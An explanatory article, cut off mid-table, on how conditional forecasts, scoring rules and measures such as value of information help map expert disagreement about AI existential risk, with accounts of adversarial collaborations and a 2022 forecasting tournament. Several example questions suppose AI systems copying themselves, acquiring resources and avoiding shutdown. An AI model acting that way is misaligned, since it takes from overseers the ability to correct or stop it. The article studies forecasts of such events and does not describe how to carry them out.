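# Mapping expert disagreement with forecasting

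## What forecasts can add to an argument between experts

Mapping expert disagreement with forecasting is a way to find out why informed people disagree about a large and distant risk. Researchers ask people on each side for the probability of the distant event and of nearer events that might bear on it, and compare the answers. The comparison can show that two people expect different things to happen soon, or that they expect the same things but would interpret them differently. It can also show that nothing due in the next few years would change either person's view much. Most of the work so far concerns existential catastrophe (broadly, human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover), and most of that concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

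*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites experts at both extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, estimates a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, holds that the chance is effectively zero. Temperament might explain such extremes more easily than it explains the disagreement among the 22 forecasters and specialists in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%, 250 times as high. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and argument, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. By then each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain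 much of the gap.

Ordinary debate is poorly suited to finding out why experts disagree. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. Two people can argue for years over whether AI "could" be catastrophic without learning whether they disagree about the technology or mean different things by "could". And a speaker whose prediction fails can always say that the event nearly happened or that it still will.

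### Forecasts that can fail

A probability forecast gives a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) for a stated event by a stated date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with the method of tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. The written rules for deciding whether the event has happened are called resolution criteria. They should pass what forecasters call the clairvoyance test: someone who could see the whole future could answer the question without asking what its author meant. The question "Will India become a nuclear power?" fails the test because India exploded a device in 1974 but declared no weapons. In 1988 Tetlock asked instead whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. Under that wording, India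 became a nuclear power in 1998, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

Clear criteria also help readers tell which claims conflict. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting, puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%, Harford reports. These estimates contradict each other even though they cover different events and dates. Extinction by 2036 would include a billion deaths by 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must also put the chance of a billion deaths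 by 2050 above 10%.

Once the deadline has passed, a scoring rule turns forecast and outcome into a number. The most common one, the Brier score, is the squared distance between them, (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 every time. (Some authors count both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

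The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. A rule that used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it would reward exaggeration. The honest 70% would have an expected score of 0.42, and a false claim of certainty would improve it to 0.30.

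The Brier score distinguishes poorly between small probabilities when a rare event occurs. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them more widely, at 4.6 and 6.9, and imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who said the event was impossible. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score for existential risk because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. Neither rule helps when the forecast is that everyone will die, since, as Harford points out, waiting for the deadline is then not a satisfactory way to find out who was right.

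### One gap, two causes

Researchers can connect the distant question to nearer ones. Call the distant event U, for ultimate question, such as AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Call a nearer event C, for crux, if learning whether it happened would change someone's forecast of U. For example, C might be that by 2030 independent testers find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. A conditional forecast, P(U|C), is the probability a person gives to U assuming C happens. Researchers already collect such forecasts from large panels. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means an event in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

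The law of total probability ties the parts to the whole:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

So a person's overall forecast is an average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think C is. An example with four invented forecasters shows why this matters.

| | Chance of C | Chance of U if C happens | Chance of U if C does not happen | Overall chance of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
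| Ana | 80% | 30% | 1% | 24.2% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 1% | 3.9% |
| Carla | 50% | 47.4% | 1% | 24.2% |
| Dev | 50% | 6.8% | 1% | 3.9% |

Ana and Ben's forecasts for U differ by 20.3 percentage points, and so do Carla and Dev's, so a survey of U alone could not distinguish the two pairs. But Ana and Ben agree about what C would mean for U and disagree only about whether C will happen. Their dispute will end in 2030, when they find out and both put U at 30% if C has happened or 1% if it has not.

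Carla and Dev agree about how likely C is and disagree about what would follow from it. A no would bring both of them to 1%. A yes would send Carla to 47.4% and leave Dev at 6.8%, a gap of 40.6 points, twice the present one. Since they think the two answers equally likely, they should expect, on average, to be exactly as far apart in 2030 as they are now. Earlier evidence about C is worth having for Ana and Ben. Carla and Dev would do better to talk about the step from C to U, and perhaps to look for another crux inside it. (Researchers put numbers on such differences with two measures, the value of information for one person and the value of discrimination for a pair.)

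Experts who give the same forecast can also disagree about the reasons for it. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the state has only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of building the bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of building the bomb if it does. Both therefore arrive at 18%. If they then learned that North Korea had survived, their forecasts would be 70 percentage points apart.

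Part of the gap between experts' forecasts may come from arithmetic. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%. Someone who averages the yearly figures will say 1%, and someone who adds them will say 100%, even though both agree on the yearly risk. The forecasters whom Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues studied came closer to compounding than to adding, but those who began with a substantial five-year risk mostly raised it too little for longer periods.

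People often have to work out their conditional forecasts when asked for them. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) describes an expert who starts with U at 10%, thinks through one related event, and finds that the resulting conditional forecasts imply 13%. Molly treats the mismatch as information about how much the related event matters. A harder problem is that two people may divide up the subject differently. Someone who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" may find two questions about government crises nearly redundant, while someone who judges each crisis separately needs both. Using a single C for both people can then miss their disagreement entirely. Molly suggests that each person forecast the other's set of questions.

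The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to such estimates because they come from no validated model or method, and policymakers may mistake guesses for measurements. This is a strong objection to basing policy on 25% or 0.1%, but a much weaker one to comparing the two figures, which only requires each figure to reflect somebody's belief. The objection is still relevant to Carla and Dev, because events will test a forecast of C but won't test P(U|C) in time to be useful, so that part of the map remains a matter of judgement.

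### Where the method came from

The oldest part of this approach is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed in the 1950s. Panel members separately give estimates and reasons, read a summary of the others' answers, and revise, usually over several rounds. Delphi's contribution was to put private judgement before discussion, so that the most confident person doesn't determine everyone's estimate. Karger and colleagues later used a version of it within their forecasting teams. A Delphi panel can still converge on a shared mistake, and the procedure doesn't include checking estimates against what happened.

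For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected and scored about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues recall that the experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. Specialists also struggled to predict better than experts from other fields. The study did not show that expert forecasts were no better than random guesses, although many readers concluded this.

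That study promised its participants anonymity and offered no prizes. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the American intelligence community, then ran an open tournament from 2011 to 2015. More than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). Five research teams competed on questions about oil prices, border clashes, changes of leadership and similar topics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its best methods for combining forecasts beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60%.

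Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters in elite teams. These "superforecasters" were generalists with a proven record, whereas researchers recruit domain experts for their knowledge of a subject. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the superforecasters kept up their performance two years in a row, although some of the academics the project consulted had expected their luck to run out. The tournaments thus gave researchers who study disagreement a comparison group whose judgement had held up under repeated scoring.

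The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed adversarial collaboration, which deals with how opponents should treat each other. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) examined a dispute about "Linda", a fictional woman with a history of activism. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be right. Ralph Hertwig held that the error would disappear if the question asked, in unambiguous words, how many of 100 such women fit each description. Kahneman expected the error to persist under some of Hertwig's wording. They designed the experiments jointly, with Mellers as arbiter. In the Linda problem, the error persisted with both of Hertwig's phrases in the first experiment, disappeared when the researchers removed an unrelated filler item, and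 returned with one phrase when they added several fillers.

The two men still disagreed afterwards, but their protocol lasted. Under it, each side names in advance the results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and the arbiter writes the answers down. The idea was older than they thought. According to the journal's *Erratum* (2001), Edwin Locke told them he had already done something similar with two other scientists, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

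Double crux applies much the same idea to conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit, taught the exercise at its workshops in the 2010s. Two people who disagree about a claim look for another claim that both their views depend on, so that either would switch sides if they changed their mind about it. In forecasting, a crux only has to change someone's forecast, and the size of the change is itself a finding. By 2022 researchers had enough of these methods to bring domain experts and superforecasters together in a tournament about existential risk.

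### How far ahead the evidence reaches

A superforecaster's record is good evidence of their accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years, because the record comes mostly from such questions. Beyond two years, it quickly becomes weaker evidence. The experts in Tetlock's earlier research were less accurate about more distant events, even within a range of only a few years.

The best evidence at longer range comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, who scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than well-educated non-specialists at forecasting which countries would declare nuclear weapons, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 across the three periods. They also beat a formula that was given the true rate of change. The two groups did about equally well at forecasting which national borders would shift,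 where specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, and error grew with time about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear question. So some people could forecast nuclear declarations 25 years ahead, but expertise did not help in forecasting border changes.

This evidence is limited. The 1988 group had thirteen members, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34. Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. He also made them answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. On that scale, the sceptics' 0.10% forecast for AI catastrophe would be rounded to zero, as would any forecast of 1%.

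Forecasts a century ahead have no track record yet. Curves fitted to the 25-year data suggest that the nuclear specialists would still beat coin-tossing after 100 years, but that is extrapolation. The 1997 group did make one forecast that can be checked, on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the others 18%. No one used one in that time, so the specialists have the better score so far. Over 100 years the figures were 40% and 42%, and the question resolves in 2097. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. The 25 years without a nuclear war also don't prove the specialists right about the danger. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of getting through those years without one would still have been 28%.

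## Measuring how far a question would change or divide opinion

Real forecasters, unlike Ana and Ben or Carla and Dev, usually disagree both about how likely C is and about what would follow from it, and a study may have dozens of candidate questions to compare. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) scores each question in two ways. The value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects the answer to C to improve their forecast of U. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between two people's forecasts of U. In that study, U was AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and nearly all the candidate questions were due to resolve by 2030.

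### What one person expects to learn

Both measures build on the logarithmic score. Suppose someone forecasts p, learns something, and moves to q. If q is the right probability, sticking with p would have cost them, on average,

KL(q‖p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. The figures below use logarithms to base 10. VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

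VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an invented forecaster, Alice. She gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. The divergence for a yes is

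0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.04092 − 0.03295 = 0.00797

and the same formula gives 0.00267 for a no. Her VOI is therefore 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

That number means little until one knows how large it could have been. Before Alice learns anything, her expected logarithmic score (where lower is better) equals the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

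H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Once she has the answer to C, her expected score is the entropy that remains, averaged over yes and no. VOI is the difference between her expected scores before and after the answer, which information theorists call the mutual information of C and U. It can't be negative, because a coherent forecaster never expects an answer to worsen her score. It can't exceed H(U), which it reaches only if the answer to C would settle U completely. For Alice, H(U) is 0.217, so her question's VOI is 2.08% of the maximum. This share is called the percent of maximum (POM). The better questions in the study had a similar POM for the concerned group.

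A question gets the lowest possible score, zero, if its answer would not change a forecaster's forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the data and code behind the study, a forecaster called Eve sees a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Eve's forecast of AI catastrophe is 3% now and would still be 3% after such a breach, so the question scores zero even if Eve cares a great deal about the breach itself.

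POM is needed because people start with different amounts to learn. The entropy of U is 0.244 at a forecast of 25% and 0.0034 at 0.1%, about a seventieth as much. Someone at 0.1% is nearly sure what will happen, so even an infallible oracle would probably just confirm it. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a question worth about 5% of the maximum to someone at 25%. This person thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer is yes, and their forecast would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. For someone at 1% who also sees a 20% chance of a yes, a question is worth about 9.5% of the maximum if a yes would raise their forecast to 3.37% and a no would lower it to 0.41%.

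The researchers asked people for only three of the four numbers in the formula and calculated the fourth, P(U|not C), from the law of total probability as (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / P(not C). The institute's software package *voivod* also has a version of VOI for people who supply all four. Asking for the fourth is a useful check because the answers can contradict one another, as they did for Molly's expert.

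### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

Alice's two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to her current forecast: 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. The same is true of anyone whose forecasts are coherent. If people expect future evidence to raise their forecast on average, they already have a reason to raise it.

A rise and a fall don't have to be equally likely. Alice thinks her forecast will probably fall, since she gives a no a 65% chance. But the fall would be 4.3 points and the rise 8 points, so they cancel when weighted by their chances. One sceptic in the study discovered the rule in conversation. They had suggested that events over the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that the forecast might already be too low, and raised it tenfold, to 0.00001%.

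The rule also limits how likely a sceptic can think they are to become much more worried. If someone at 0.1% gives a chance r of reaching 1% or higher, those cases contribute at least r × 1% to the present forecast of 0.1%. So r can be at most 10%, and it can be that high only if every other outcome would take the person to zero. By the same argument, they can give at most a 0.4% chance of reaching 25%, where the median concerned participant began.

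The limit is much looser in the other direction. Someone at 25% can coherently give a 75% chance to ending up at 0.1%, provided they expect to be certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases. So when both sides are coherent, a sceptic can't foresee moving much, and any large convergence that both foresee has to come mostly from the concerned side becoming less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues mention the 10% limit as one possible reason why questions resolving by 2030 explained so little of the disagreement.

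People can break these rules by accident. In the researchers' example, someone gives a colleague a 1% chance of leaving work on time, a 10% chance of getting out of a meeting by 5:30, and a 50% chance of leaving on time if the meeting ends by then. The last two figures imply at least a 5% chance of leaving on time, which contradicts the 1%. The researchers asked participants to revise incoherent forecasts. Of 647 sets, they dropped six that stayed incoherent and seven more that implied a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% after a "no" answer. A coherent set of forecasts doesn't show that the participant would actually update as predicted.

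### What the answer would do to a pair

VOD needs a measure of how far apart two people are. If Alice's forecast is a and Bob's is b, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

The first term is what Bob would gain in logarithmic score by adopting Alice's forecast if she is right. The second is what Alice would gain by adopting his if he is right. For a yes-or-no event the sum simplifies to the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). VOD is the expected fall in this disagreement:

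VOD = D now − [P(C) × D after a yes + P(not C) × D after a no]

A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux.

The formula uses a single P(C), but the two people may give very different probabilities for C. The researchers pool these using the geometric mean of odds. They convert both probabilities to odds, multiply the odds, take the square root, and convert the result back to a probability. One advantage of this method is that the pooled chances of C and not C still add up to one. The result is also closer to the more extreme forecast than an ordinary average would be. For forecasts of 25% and 1%, the pooled figure is about 5.5%, while the ordinary average is 13%.

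The study's main illustration concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of AI catastrophe now | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement now is 0.59 × log(1.5/0.0101) = 1.28. If AGI arrives, both will be at 60% and the disagreement will be zero. If it doesn't, Bob will fall to 0.4% and the disagreement will rise to about 1.5. Their pooled chance of AGI is exactly 50%, so the expected disagreement is about 0.77 and VOD is about 0.52.

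For VOD, the best possible question would remove the whole disagreement, so POM is VOD divided by the current disagreement. Here it is about 40%. Ana and Ben's question scores 100%, because either answer would leave them in complete agreement. The question for Alice and Bob, another of the study's invented pairs, scores 99.3%. Alice is now at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI brought transformative economic growth by 2030 and to less than 1% if it didn't.

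In the AGI example, Alice's forecast of an AI catastrophe is 60% with or without AGI, so the question has no value of information for her, and only Bob's forecast can change. She is almost sure that AGI is coming and that Bob will then forecast 60% too. Bob is almost sure that AGI isn't coming, so he expects their disagreement on this measure to grow from 1.28 to about 1.52. The VOD of 0.52 is based on a 50% chance of AGI, which neither of them believes.

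Rosenberg and colleagues use such differences in a variant of VOI that combines one group's possible updates with the other group's P(C). It estimates how much one side expects the other to learn. One question, discussed below, was whether evaluators would find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI models. The sceptics' median VOI for it was 0.00000076 with their own P(C) and 0.000091 with the concerned group's, about 120 times as high. The researchers suggest that such a discrepancy is an opportunity for a bet.

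### Blake and Yael

METR (then called ARC Evals) is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question about evaluators was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The researchers ranked all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant by the share of disagreement the question would remove. They picked the middle pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

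| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | 16.5 |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would therefore drive them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react, while a no would bring them closer. On the logarithmic measure, their disagreement is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. Their pooled chance of a yes is 22.17%, so the no gets more weight and the average is 0.466. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 5.35% and say that the gap should fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

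The figure of 21.48 appears to come from reducing 22.7 points by 5.35%, which applies a percentage from the logarithmic scale to a gap in percentage points. Averaging the gaps themselves gives 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. This difference is small, and the choice of whose probability of a yes to use matters more. The expected gap is 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, the same as now, and 20.9 points with Blake's 15%.

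This follows from the law of total probability. Neither forecaster can expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so each can expect the gap to shrink only if the other moves. Blake's two possible forecasts are only 0.024 points apart, so Yael expects almost no change. Yael's forecast would be 11.1 points higher after a yes than after a no, and Blake thinks Yael overrates the chance of a yes by 16.5 points, so Blake expects Yael's forecast to fall by 0.165 × 11.1 = 1.8 points. If they agreed about P(C), the chance of a yes, neither would expect the gap in points to change. The published 5% is roughly a compromise between Blake, who expects an 8% reduction, and Yael, who expects none.

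Under one theorem from economics, both people should expect to converge. In *Information Validates the Prior* (2020), Kartik, Lee and Suen show that, under certain ordering conditions, Anne expects that the more informative the evidence is, the closer it will bring Bob's forecast, on average, to her current one, and Bob expects the same of her. The theorem assumes that the two start with different beliefs but agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if either of them were right, as the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains.

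Blake and Yael don't meet that condition. By Bayes' rule, Blake's forecasts imply a 16.5% chance of a yes if a catastrophe is coming and 15.0% if it isn't, so for Blake the finding would be almost no evidence either way. Yael's forecasts imply 42% and 28%. Because they disagree about what the test would show as well as how likely a catastrophe is, the theorem doesn't imply that Yael should expect Blake to move toward Yael's view.

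### Logarithms or percentage points

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many participants' forecasts were tiny, and they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the divergence used in VOI is still nearly nine times as large for the move from 15% to 18%. As a share of what each person could possibly learn, the move from 0.1% to 0.2% is about six times as large, so POM, unlike VOI, gives small probabilities the weight the researchers wanted.

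The natural alternative is the Brier score, for which the expected improvement is P(C) × P(not C) × (P(U|C) − P(U|not C))² and the maximum is P(U) × (1 − P(U)). For the person at 25% described earlier, switching to the Brier score barely changes the question's value, from about 5% of the maximum to 4.7%. For the person at 1%, the value falls from 9.5% to 1.4%. Any claim that sceptics found a question informative therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

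Using logarithms can also change whether a question appears to divide a pair. In percentage points, Carla and Dev expect their gap to stay the same. On the logarithmic measure, their disagreement should grow by 22%. This measure gives wide gaps disproportionate weight, so the average of one wide gap and no gap exceeds their current disagreement. An analyst would therefore call the question neutral using percentage points but divergent using logarithms.

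The logarithmic measure has a weakness at very low probabilities, where people can barely tell one forecast from another. One sceptic initially gave a forecast of 0.0000001% and later corrected it to 0.0001%, explaining that the first figure was a typing error. The gap between this sceptic and someone at 25% is about 25 percentage points before and after the correction, but the logarithmic disagreement falls by about a third, from 2.13 to 1.38.

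### Red flags and green flags

VOI and VOD both weight each answer by its probability, so an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen can get a low score. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately. A red flag is an event that would greatly raise someone's forecast of catastrophe if it happened, however unlikely it is, and a green flag is one that would greatly lower it.

A red flag for the sceptics was a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second, within three years of the first, would have to kill 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3% if both happened but gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so the question ranked low on VOI. For the concerned group, a red flag was a declared war between major powers lasting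 at least a year. It would raise their median from 25% to 40%, and they gave it an 11.5% chance.

The concerned group's most striking green flag was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. It would count only if experts chosen by the concerned side judged that most people who had thought carefully about the solution agreed it should work. The median forecast given such a solution was 2%, but the median probability of getting one by 2030 was 5%. Someone who started at 25% and gave those two answers would get a POM of about 1.9%. Alice's question would move her only from 20% to 28% or 15.7%, but it scores slightly higher because both answers are reasonably likely.

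Questions with a high VOI are more useful to a researcher deciding what to investigate, since the answer will probably teach somebody something. A government drawing up emergency plans needs the red flags more, because it has to know which events should change its policy, even if none of them happens.

Neither list shows which events would make AI safer or more dangerous. Participants gave their forecast for a world in which the event had happened, and most seem to have included everything else they would infer about that world from the event. For example, new regulation might reduce the risk, but legislators might also have passed it because AI had become alarming. A forecaster could therefore be more worried after such a law passed without thinking the law was harmful.

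## A tournament that put experts and superforecasters together

The gap that Rosenberg and colleagues later tried to explain had shown up in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, gave probabilities for human extinction and for lesser catastrophes, then spent months trying to change one another's minds. The organisers, among them Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, hoped that the two groups would end up close together. They didn't. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two group sizes the wrong way round. The tables in the same post count 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if there had been only 80.)

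### Recruitment, stages and prizes

Karger describes the project's origins in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). People were widely citing a table of personal estimates of the risks to humanity from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of many experts' views on all these risks but couldn't find one.

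The organizers wrote to people in universities, industry and think tanks, and a public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members treat existential risk as a priority. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning it was made up of people willing to take part rather than a random draw from any profession. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) quote the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

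That difference may have made the gap between the groups look larger than it would in a broader sample, but other kinds of selection would have made it look smaller. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to join, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, which gave the organisers a baseline for measuring persuasion. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts from every field, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons throughout, producing more than five million words.

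Everyone answered questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. Catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, as in the institute's 2026 survey, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Both definitions are demanding, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) points out that the Black Death might not count as a catastrophe, since it killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades.

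For the shorter-term questions, the organisers put money in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. They also paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. Neither arrangement rewards accuracy about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions.

### Paying people to predict each other

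Reciprocal scoring compares each forecast with other forecasters' views instead of the unknown outcome, so an organiser can score a question about 2100 within days. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two separate groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group. Once everyone has answered, the organiser measures the squared distance between each prediction and the other group's median, and pays more for smaller distances.

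For each long-range question in the tournament, participants gave their own forecast and predicted both the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer. Only the predictions of each group's answer counted towards a prize, but the published results mostly use participants' own forecasts.

The method rewards accuracy only if forecasters expect the other group to get near the truth, because then the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one. But any answer wins if everybody gives it. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say zero without any effort, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. If all three say zero, or all three say 100 million, none of them can gain by doing better research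 alone. These low-effort answers stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious modelling, and if everyone expects such modelling to lead to the same number.

The paper also has a model that shows how the payment could encourage conformity. Let θ be the best possible answer, f the forecast a person submits, and m the average of everyone's forecasts. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the person's payoff is

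−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)²

where α is how much they care about the truth for its own sake and π is the size of the prize. Their best choice is a weighted average:

f = (α × own estimate of θ + π × expected m) / (α + π)

If forecasters think the others are unbiased, they expect m to equal their own estimate of θ, so their best strategy is to report that estimate honestly. But if someone believes the answer is 10% and expects the others to say 2%, and π is three times α, the best forecast to submit is (10% + 3 × 2%)/4 = 4%. Raising the prize increases effort, but it also pulls the submitted forecast closer to 2%.

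Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. They say forecasters also have little reason to ignore evidence on the assumption that the others lack it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To discourage laziness and collusion, they suggest requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions and keeping team membership anonymous.

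These answers suit forecasters who trust one another's judgement better than they suit the tournament, because its participants worked for months and still disagreed widely. A worried expert who understood the superforecasters could win the prize by predicting a low number while still believing a high one. The organisers at least let people do this openly by asking for their personal forecasts separately.

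The main experimental evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from forecasts less than four weeks ahead. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group entered a random draw. The median error was −0.53 with payment for accuracy, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group, on a scale where lower is better and the control group's mean is zero. On a measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than payment for accuracy, at −0.51 against −0.61.

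So predicting superforecasters was nearly as good an incentive as predicting the truth. But the superforecasters were an excellent target because they were the most accurate people in that experiment, with a median error of −0.87. Nobody knows whether they are a good target for questions about 2100. In their 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues called such measures a "silver standard", to be used warily and trusted only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help predict real events.

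### What the two groups forecast

The table gives median forecasts at the end of the tournament. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
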